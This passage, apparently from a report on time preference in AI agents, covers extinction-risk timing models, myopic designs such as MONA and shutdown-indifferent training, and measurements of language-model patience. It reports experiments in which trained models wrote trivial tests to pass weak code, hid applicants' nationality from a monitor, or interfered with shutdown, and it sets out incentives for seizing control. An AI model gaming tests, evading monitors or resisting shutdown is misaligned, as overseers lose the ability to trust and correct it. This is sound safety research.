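The undiscounting agent also has to give up far more to respect rights. In the first example, it loses an expected 60 billion life-years by obeying the rule, while the 1% agent loses nothing because it would have rejected the policy anyway. The more patient the agent, the more it could gain by finding a loophole that lets it sacrifice people now. Rights would protect present people from such an agent only if it never weighed those rights against total welfare.

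### Delay and risk for everyone who might live

Decisions about how fast to develop AI involve a choice between present and future people. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated what humanity loses by settling space later, a loss he called astronomical waste. If an average star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives.

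Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more for humanity than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses only about 1% of a billion-year future, while extinction loses all of it. By this reasoning, lowering the risk of *existential catastrophe* (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

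This argument counts everyone who might ever live, and it works only if the discount rate is very close to zero. At a rate of ρ, a delay of T years loses a share 1 − e^(−ρT) of the future's value. Removing a 1% risk therefore justifies a delay of at most about 0.01/ρ years, which is ten years at a rate of 0.1%, one year at 1% and four months at 3%.

Even an agent that doesn't discount has a reason not to wait too long, because something else could destroy humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of launching an advanced AI system. In a model of this kind, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success exceeds the yearly background risk, as it was for the very patient agent waiting to take control. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and safety research removes 10%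 of the remaining AI risk each year. If the years before launch add little to the total value, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%.

Discounting at 1% would raise that figure to about 9.5%, because an impatient agent wants the better future sooner. Here impatience harms future people and also exposes everyone alive to a larger risk of death. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks.

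### Delay and risk for people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks the same question from what he calls a person-affecting stance, which counts only people who already exist. Because all of them will die fairly soon without some medical breakthrough, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never, and the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

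(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The limit is so high partly because of what the formula leaves out. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die, so the formula treats a 96% risk of killing everyone the same as a plan certain to kill 96% of them and give the rest 1,400 years each. Anyone who believes in rights will see a large difference between the two. The formula also compares only going ahead now with never going ahead, which ignores the option of waiting until the system is safer.

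His next models include that option. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety improves. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. The risk of killing everyone would be about 19% after the shorter delay and 15% after the longer one. Both are much higher than the 0.9% in the model that counts all future people, mainly because the background risk of an individual dying is much larger than that of humanity going extinct.

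Discounting makes people wait longer here because it removes much of the weight of the centuries of extra life that make up most of the benefit, while the risk of dying at launch is close and keeps nearly all of its weight. But Bostrom finds the effect can reverse if life after launch is also better. The table assumes an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and its figures come from his tables and formulas.

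| Life after a successful launch | Best delay with no discounting | Best delay at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

By his formulas, the effect reverses once life after launch is about 1.23 times as good as now. If safety improves by only 1% a year, it reverses at about 3.4 times. So we can't say whether an impatient planner would be more careful with AI without knowing what that planner expects to gain.

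People alive now also have conflicting interests. With no discounting and the other numbers from the first row of the table, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live, who would accept a 48% risk of death. For someone with 60 years left, the optimal wait is nearly 13 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 13%. He concludes that old, sick, poor and unhappy people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

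Bostrom argues that the best launch date moves even earlier if a planner gives extra weight to people who are worse off. He considers an opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour the young and a later launch. He rejects it because old age is unattractive mainly for reasons such as illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove.

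Bostrom also lets the pace of safety research vary. Researchers are likely to learn most just after a dangerous system exists, when they can study it directly, so these models often favour developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or never end. If the people in charge always expect to live for decades, each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

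Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In an online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and called it one possible member of a "moral parliament". One commenter there still expected people to quote the paper as a case for speeding up. The person-affecting stance may also misdescribe the people it is meant to serve, since many of them care about what happens after they die. Bostrom accepts that people can have such preferences, but his models leave them out.

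The two arguments therefore differ mainly in whose welfare they count. An agent that counts only existing people gives no weight to anyone born in the year 3000, even at a discount rate of zero. Bostrom had already said in 2003 that someone with this view has more reason to hurry.

### How much extinction risk would a planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose whether to let AI take control. Without AI in control, consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever. If AI takes control and shares humanity's goals, growth might rise to 30%, but if it doesn't share them, everyone dies at once. They calculate the extinction risk at which the planner is indifferent between letting AI take control and accepting slow growth.

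The answer depends heavily on η, the same η as in the Ramsey rule. At η = 1, utility is logarithmic and can rise without limit. Growiec and Prettner prefer η = 1.5, which they consider more realistic and which gives utility an upper limit. The last column covers another gamble, in which growth is 30% but extinction is certain to follow at some date.

| Discount rate | Acceptable risk at η = 1 | Acceptable risk at η = 1.5 | Earliest acceptable extinction at η = 1.5 |
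|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

At η = 1, a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk because the benefits of fast growth keep adding up for as long as the planner looks ahead. At very low discount rates, the acceptable risk approaches 94%. At η = 1.5, patience mostly lowers the acceptable risk. Consumption gets close to the ceiling with or without AI, so fast growth mainly gets people there sooner, and a patient planner won't risk the whole future for that. When extinction is certain but comes later, patience makes the planner stricter at both values of η.

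The 0.28% figure depends on an assumption that seems unrealistic. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. At η = 1.5, life is already 99.5% as good as it could ever be, so no amount of growth would justify a risk above about half a percent. If consumption today were 50 times the minimum, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 9% at a 3% discount rate and 2.5% at 0.2%. A more patient agent would still accept less risk, but it would no longer be true that almost no risk is acceptable.

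Growiec and Prettner's planner is much more cautious than Bostrom's even at 9%, again mainly because it has more to lose. In their model, humanity would live on without AI, and AI would only increase consumption. In Bostrom's, everyone whose welfare counts would die without AI, and AI would give them centuries of life. Growiec and Prettner accept that a planner would take more risk if AI also reduced other threats to people's lives, but think those threats are much smaller than the risk from AI whose goals might be wrong.

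If extinction were otherwise certain in 100 years, a planner with η = 1 and 30% growth would also be willing to give up 27% of consumption every year to prevent it at a discount rate of 5%, 92% at 3% and nearly all of it at 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion is more reliable than their exact limits on risk, because actual spending is close to zero as a share of the economy.

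The discount rate also depends on whether the planner counts total or average welfare. If the rate of pure time preference is ρ and the population grows at n a year, a planner who counts everyone discounts the average person's welfare at ρ − n. With 1% population growth, a 3% rate of pure time preference therefore works like 2%. Counting everyone also gives the planner a reason to want more people, which an agent that maximises average welfare lacks. Growiec and Prettner point out that such an agent might prefer a small population and could pursue one by means ranging from birth control to killing.

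### Who should choose the rate?

One option is to copy people's impatience. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) define an agent as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future discounted social welfare. They include the discount factor because people prefer immediate rewards.

Their model assumes that the population and its preferences never change. The people who wait for a benefit are then the same people who receive it, so it is reasonable to respect their impatience, just as a bank lets its customers decide when to spend their savings. Once new people are born, the same discount factor gives less weight to the welfare of those born later, and one person's impatience about their own benefits doesn't justify discounting someone else's welfare.

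It is also unclear which measure of human impatience the agent should copy. Thaler's experiment asked people about their own money, and the discount rates implied by their answers varied greatly with the delay. Such choices reflect debts, distrust and better uses for cash as well as pure time preference. People's choices about their grandchildren or their country may be a better guide, but researchers have measured these less often.

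Impatience does have a practical advantage for Berdoz and Wattenhofer, who want a mathematical guarantee that the agent stays close to the best policy. Their proof requires the agent's model of the world to be very accurate, and the error it allows shrinks in proportion to (1−γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the requirement a million times stricter. If the agent may miss the best total by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, the requirement becomes 10,000 times stricter. A designer might therefore choose a high rate because it makes the agent easier to verify, even though nobody thinks later people matter less. (The next section looks at how a shorter horizon can make even a well-meaning agent worse for people.)

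The alternative is to choose ρ by moral argument, as Stern did. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", but experts disagree about the right value. In a 2018 study, Moritz Drupp and colleagues reported a survey of about 200 experts in which the most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the average was 1.1%. Nordhaus objected to Stern's approach partly because it replaces the preferences people show in markets with a philosopher's judgement.

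An agent that is unsure of the right rate can't avoid the problem by averaging. If it gives equal probability to rates of zero and 1% and averages the weights they imply, an outcome in a thousand years gets half its full weight. In the earlier example, the policy's expected gain becomes 50 billion life-years against a loss of about 36 billion, so the agent adopts it. It would adopt the policy whenever it gave the zero rate more than about a 34% chance of being right. As with an uncertain hazard rate, the lowest rate largely determines how much weight the far future gets. In a moral parliament, where each view gets votes in proportion to its probability, supporters of the 1% rate could insist on limits to what the agent may take from people now.

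A few people may decide whether to deploy such systems. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be political leaders or the heads of AI companies, and suggest that these people are unusually willing to take risks. The deciders and everyone who could object are alive now, so later generations depend on what present people choose to give them.

A low ρ with firm limits on what the agent may impose on anyone seems better than a high ρ. A high ρ protects present people only by ignoring later ones, and it doesn't protect present people at all when they bear the risk of a hasty launch. The limits need to cover risk as well as certain harm, and people need to be able to revise both the limits and the rate. People alive now can notice the hardship caused by a rate that is too low and raise it, but the people harmed by a rate that is too high may not be born until long after anyone could undo the damage.

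## Can a short horizon protect people?

Patience usually strengthens an agent's reason to take control away from people, so designers might make an agent safer by making it short-sighted. Researchers usually call this idea *myopia*. In Saklakov's model, for example, an agent with a 1% chance of shutdown per step leaves people in control if its effective horizon is below about 11 steps, even when taking control carries no penalty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short planning horizon among several ways to limit dangerous plans, along with narrow knowledge and a restricted set of actions.

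### An oracle with an end date

The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes a simple version for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle gets value from truthful answers until a fixed date and from nothing after it. Deceiving people takes time, because the oracle has to devise a plan, carry it out and wait for the results. If the results would arrive after the fixed date, the plan has no value to it.

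Suppose honest answers earn the oracle 1 unit a day, while a plot would earn it nothing for 60 days and then 1,000 units a day. If the end date is 30 days away, honesty earns 30 units and the plot earns nothing, but if it is 61 days away, honesty earns 61 units and the plot earns 1,000.

Steep discounting is less reliable than an end date because a large enough gain can outweigh it. An oracle with γ = 0.9 per day has an effective horizon of ten days, but it still values the plot at about 18 units, compared with 10 for honesty.

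The post adds that an oracle might work out a plot it has no time to carry out. If people reward it for describing the plot, it has no reason to hide it, so it could help them watch other AI systems. The oracle also needs a clock it can't tamper with, and the post suggests basing the clock on a physical process such as radioactive decay.

An end date removes the motive for slow plots, but like any hard cut-off it also removes any concern about harm after that date.

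### Where is the turning point?

One answer in an online discussion of myopia describes a spectrum of horizons, from very long to very short. If an agent has the right goals, the best horizon is unlimited, or whatever people would endorse on reflection. Shortening it somewhat makes things worse, because the agent uses up resources for short-term prosperity. The agent becomes less destructive and easier to control only when the horizon is very short.

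To illustrate the first part of this argument, suppose a benevolent agent manages people's wealth, which returns 5% a year. Utility is logarithmic, and each year the agent plans for the next T years without discounting within them. It therefore spends 1/T of the wealth each year. With a 40-year horizon the wealth grows by 2.5% a year, and with a 20-year horizon it stays constant. With a ten-year horizon it shrinks by 5% a year, so after 50 years people have about 8% of it left.

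The turning point depends on how much the agent can do before its horizon ends. Suppose an indifferent agent has a horizon of T hours and needs d hours to take control, during which it earns nothing. If control then multiplies its hourly reward by m, and the attempt is sure to succeed, taking control pays when

m(T − d) > T, that is, when d < T(1 − 1/m)

If control brings ten times the reward, an agent with a 24-hour horizon will try to take control if it can succeed within 21.6 hours. With a one-hour horizon, the limit is 54 minutes. An agent that would need a week has no reason to try in either case, so a horizon that is safe for a weak agent can be dangerous for a stronger one.

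A very capable agent might do enormous damage within hours. If it thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, it can do about six weeks of thinking in an hour, and it could run many copies of itself at once. The damage can also last long past the agent's horizon. The forum answer calls even a horizon of seconds risky, because everything would depend on the agent being unable to do much harm in that time. For this reason, some researchers favour extreme myopia, in which a system considers only how to do the specific task it was given, not the later consequences.

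### Letting people do the looking ahead

Designers can make even an extremely myopic agent useful for tasks that take planning. They ask people to judge how each possible action will affect the future, and they reward the agent immediately for choosing actions that people rate highly. Paul Christiano proposed such *approval-directed agents* in 2014.

If the ratings exactly matched the long-run value of each action, the agent would behave like a patient agent with the right goals. It would be no easier to build safely, though, because someone would first have to work out those values. The hope is that people's rough judgements are more trustworthy than a machine's long-range plan for a slightly wrong goal, because long-range planning can turn a small error in the goal into a large error in behaviour.

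Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to a high total of present and future rewards. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The discount factor is zero, so the agent can benefit from a long plan only if the overseer recognises each step as a good one.

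Suppose a helpful action brings 1 unit now, and the overseer expects it to do 4 units of good later. A harmful action also brings 1 unit now, but lets the agent tamper with its score and collect 100 units later. The overseer sees no benefit in the harmful action and gives it zero approval, even without noticing the tampering. An ordinary agent that is patient enough learns the harmful action. A MONA agent learns the helpful one, because it gets 5 units for that action (1 now plus 4 in approval) and only 1 for the harmful one.

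Farquhar and colleagues aim this method at *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. MONA addresses only hacks that need several steps. If a single action can fool the overseer, the agent still has a reason to take it. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and it can't do unacceptable harm. That could be a severe restriction for a superhuman agent.

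The method also makes whose welfare counts depend on the overseers' foresight. If overseers consider only the next five years, they will approve an action that causes a disaster in year six, and the agent will learn to take it. A MONA agent can protect people born a century from now only if its overseers care about them, and only as well as the overseers can foresee what would harm them.

### Does MONA work?

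Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small experiments, which they designed so that ordinary training would go wrong.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It got reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so that poor code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden, high-quality ones. The researchers had first told the model to be a bad programmer, to give it something to learn, which makes the result less informative about normal training.

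In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on the loans using only its summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the model was trained with MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

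The researchers think the ordinary model already tended not to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide it. They once reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions, and the model still hid nationality.

The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the game. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published results, in which an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games, while a MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

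That agent had a perfect source of approval, which real overseers can't provide. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and found that the agent could still do well if it optimised over a somewhat longer horizon, but that longer horizons also made cheating more likely. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, his best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low success rate may be mostly due to too little training.

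Overseers also have to base approval on predicted rather than observed results. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the decisions again depended on nationality. Overseers who judge actions by their actual results bring back much of the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove.

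The drawback is that the agent can't learn a brilliant strategy that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. Overseers would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, both for this reason and because today's reward hacking is usually detectable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes the same loss of performance and warns that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval.

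The mathematics of MONA points to the same danger. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control its present approval. The agent might therefore mislead a human rater if it can do so in one step, and a superintelligence might be very good at that.

### Preferences only between futures of equal length

Another proposal lets the agent plan far ahead but stops it from caring about when people shut it down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until shutdown. A paperclip-making agent trained this way prefers 20 paperclips to 10 if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. It has no preference between futures with different shutdown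 times, and chooses between them at random.

This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference. If an agent is exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, one extra paperclip in the longer future will make it prefer the late one. Thornley's agent would still choose at random even if the longer future contained a million more paperclips. He compares this with someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

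Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, an agent with such preferences ignores how its actions change the chance of each shutdown time. The agent adds up how well it would do if shut down at each possible time, without weighting these results by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent would make 10 paperclips before an early shutdown and 1,000 before a late one, and the shutdown has a 10% chance of being late. The agent could raise that chance to 90% by making one fewer paperclip in either case.

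| | Expected paperclips | Thornley's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |
| Delay shutdown | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 999 = 900 | 9 + 999 = 1,008 |

An ordinary paperclip-maker resists shutdown because resisting gives it about eight times as many paperclips on average. Thornley's agent does not resist, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whenever shutdown came.

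To train such an agent, designers reduce its reward when it repeats a trajectory length and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Since it can't deliberately alternate, it does best by choosing at random. Researchers have tested a reward function that multiplies the normal reward by λ^(a−(i−1)/k), where i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that picked the long trajectory in the first four rounds gets 81% of the normal reward for picking it again and 123% for switching.

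*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) tested this training method on simple agents, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied it to more advanced ones. The more advanced agents collected coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. On grids they had not seen in training, they collected about 75% of the coin value available for the run length they chose. This was 11% or 18% more than agents with ordinary rewards collected, depending on the training algorithm. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for choosing randomly between run lengths, on a scale where always choosing the same one of two lengths scores 0 and an even split scores 1. A split of about 79% to 21% would score 0.75. A language model that answered written versions of the task scored 1.0 for coins and 0.96 for randomness.

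*Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that these tests measure performance relative to trajectory length. An agent that picks a short trajectory and collects the only coin within reach gets the maximum score, even if a longer trajectory would have given it twice as much.

An online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a harder test, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The new training cut the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. It also almost eliminated cases in which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice. These results are encouraging because the models had not trained on such choices, but a 23% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high for a dangerous agent.

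Even perfect training of this kind would remove only one reason to harm people. If taking people's land would produce more paperclips for every possible shutdown time, Thornley's agent would still prefer to take it. People would have to notice and switch the agent off in time, and it would give no weight to whether its plan also disabled the switch.

### Goals that reach past the training

Training an agent with a short horizon doesn't guarantee that it will have one. If developers train an agent on one-hour tasks, they discourage it from sacrificing reward within the hour for something later. But an agent that wants something next year, and does well on every task in the meantime so that developers will keep it, would get just as much reward as a truly myopic agent, so developers couldn't tell the two apart by their training scores.

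Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. An agent could still carry out long reward hacks for other reasons, such as a lasting character that developers have given it. Myopic training can also unintentionally produce far-sighted behaviour. For example, language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

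In an online exchange about this problem, one participant argued that thinking about the long term and caring about it are hard to separate, because a program that thinks well about the distant future would probably care about it too. Another replied that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an agent could understand the future perfectly and still prefer one paperclip now to 100 in a minute. The first participant agreed that this was possible but thought it very unnatural, and doubted that anyone knew how to train such an agent.

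The reply is right that a capable myopic agent is possible, for the same reason that a rational agent can have pure time preference. But that doesn't tell developers how to get one, and for safety they need to know what their training will actually produce. (The next section looks at how patient current language models are.)

### Recklessness near the end

A finite horizon can also encourage an agent to gamble. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards, and who has to stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has left, so someone else bears the rest of a large loss. The paper calls this *limited liability*, as with the owners of a bankrupt company.

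In the paper's example, an AI assistant with one round left has built up 10 units of user satisfaction. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one.

| Action | Possible results | True expected value | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

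The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent chooses the extreme one because it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. If it had many rounds left, it would also care about being able to continue. If it assumed that future rounds would be equally valuable whatever it did now, it would ask for detail instead if it expected more than 160 units from those rounds.

A fixed end date has a similar effect even without a budget, because the agent ignores any harm that appears afterwards. People can't deter a last-minute gamble, because any punishment would come after that date. Designers could penalize the agent immediately for expected later harm, as approval does, but they would again have to foresee that harm.

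### Would an agent keep its short horizon?

An agent that can rewrite itself might change how it discounts. In an online discussion, one participant objected that discounting would be a shackle that a capable agent would eventually remove. Another answered that discounting is part of what the agent wants. An agent that cares about near-term results won't make itself more patient, because its patient successor would achieve less in the near term.

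The reply holds for an agent that discounts exponentially, because it will later make the same trade-offs it would choose today. But a hyperbolic agent has reason to change how it will choose later. If the agent in the earlier example, with k = 0.2 per day, foresaw that it would take the $100 instead of waiting for the $110, it would pay up to 99 cents now to prevent the switch.

If this agent could lock in all its later trade-offs, it would keep the weights it gives each date today, which flatten out over time. On day 1,000, the rewritten agent would discount the following day by only 0.1%, while the original agent would discount it by 17%. A designer who relied on a steep hyperbolic curve to keep an agent short-sighted could therefore end up with a very patient one.

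Time inconsistency doesn't always lead to patience. Suppose an agent always cares only about the next ten hours. At noon it cares about nothing after 10 p.m., so it doesn't want its 5 p.m. self to give up anything before 10 p.m. for later hours. If it could rewrite its goal at noon, it would fix the end of its horizon at 10 p.m.

Thornley's agents might also want to change because they are vulnerable to *money pumps*, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Such an agent might swap a good long future for a short one, and then swap that for a worse long future, because it has no preference between the two futures in either trade. If it noticed the danger, it might give itself a full set of preferences, including one about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think sticking to the plan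 is irrational, but he argues that for safety it only matters that agents can do this and can be trained to do it.

An agent that keeps its own short horizon may still build something with a longer one. Suppose people ask an agent to write a program that will run a factory, and reward the agent for the first hour of output. The agent has no reason to seek long-term goals for the program, but it also has no reason to avoid them if they help during that hour. A completely myopic agent would also let someone make it patient if agreeing brought a slightly higher immediate reward.

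### Can short-horizon systems do alignment research?

Short-horizon systems might be most valuable if they could help people ensure that more powerful AI is safe. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that such systems could do much of this work, including looking for bugs in code, running short experiments, attacking security systems to find weaknesses, and writing research papers under frequent supervision. None of these tasks seems to require an agent that wants something years from now.

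On the opposing view, which Carlsmith associates with Yudkowsky and Soares, safety will require some large, long-term project that people can't carry out by themselves. Only a superhuman AI that aims at distant results could do it, and people have most reason to fear that kind of AI.

Carlsmith replies that people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the immediate reward for each proposal. If the person can tell good steps from bad ones, and the AI can't seize control of the rewards, its best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the money, even though it has no long-term goal of its own.

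This answers the claim that long-term results always require an agent with long-term goals, but the answer depends on how well people can check the steps. Carlsmith accepts that some safety work may be too hard to check. He adds that if an AI fools its supervisors for immediate reward, it would produce plans that look good but fail, rather than plans for taking over. That is a milder failure in most jobs, but in safety research it could still be disastrous if people relied on a bad plan to control a much more dangerous system.

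Carlsmith also takes seriously the worries that developers may be unable to control which goals their systems learn, that someone could easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-horizon one, and that short-horizon methods may not compete with training long-horizon agents directly. Competition may be the hardest to deal with, because it would remain even if developers solved the technical problems. Companies want to be profitable next year, and developers care about distant results even in ordinary safety training. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb, for example, even if nobody will set it off for ten years. He therefore thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals even if they could do the necessary safety research without them.

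## How patient are current AI systems?

Researchers have tried to measure the patience of language models mostly by asking them to choose between hypothetical payments now and later. Some experiments found models several times more patient than people, some found them less patient, and others found no stable time preference, with one small model producing all three results.

### Training, choices and task length

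Three quantities can be taken as an AI system's patience: the discount factor used in training, the patience it shows in its choices, and its task time horizon.

Developers choose the discount factor, γ, used in training. It applies per step, and steps can be very short. If each word a model writes is a step and γ is 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 words. A developer can also set γ to 1 and train on tasks that last an hour, so that every result within the hour counts in full and later results don't count at all.

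A trained system's choices can differ from this number. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) describes a student who can write a report on any of four days. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort on the first day, then 2, 4 and 7 on the following days, and the report is worth 14. Reinforcement learning with γ = 1 produced a policy that writes the report on the first day. The researchers also asked a language model to play students with different grades, and trained policies to copy its choices. These policies put the report off, and the lower the student's grades, the later they wrote it.

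People procrastinate like this if they give full weight to today's effort and, say, 40% to any later effort. One unit today then feels worse than two tomorrow, which count as only 0.8. For the same reason, they put the work off again on the second and third days, until it takes 7 units. A system that learns by imitation can pick up this habit even though no such discounting appears in its training formula.

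A *task time horizon* measures a system's ability as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

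That figure is very uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task collection as nearly saturated. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence interval extended up to 2.3 times the estimate of about five hours.

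Even a precise figure wouldn't measure patience, because the model never chooses between an earlier result and a later one. Researchers set the task and score the outcome. The 16 hours is how long a human expert would take, and the model may need far less time. A myopic system could complete a long task if overseers rewarded each good step, as in MONA. Failure may only mean that the system can't write the code, however patient it is.

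### $1,000 now or more later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the patience of language models by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000, paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. For example, if a model values $2,000 in 12 months as much as $1,000 now, it gives money a year away half the weight of money now.

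The discount weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls fast at first and then flattens, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But they excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models that did.

They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of the curve can't establish this, because a hyperbola can be very steep. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbola leaves less than 2% of the value after 60 months, while an exponential curve at 1% a month leaves 55%. A hyperbola might not reflect impatience either, since doubt about whether a promise will hold can produce the same curve, as the earlier example of the stranger with a million dollars showed. The model may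 also have learned from its training text how people usually answer such questions.

An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. It used sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Those models are now old, but a newer result also suggests that small models are less patient than people.

### One questionnaire and two answers

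*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 questions, such as whether one would rather have $31 today or $85 in a week. Researchers use the answers to estimate k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve, per day of delay.

The human comparison group had a k of 0.013. The models' values ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0041, so the paper claims that language models discount 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. The highest value comes from a model that the researchers had told to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, the range is 5 to 8 times.

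They then tried another method on two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B. For each question, they raised or lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model changed its answer. The last column of the table is calculated from k.

| Respondent | Method | k per day | Value now of $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | questionnaire | 0.013 | $30 |
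| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | questionnaire | 0.0016 | $78 |
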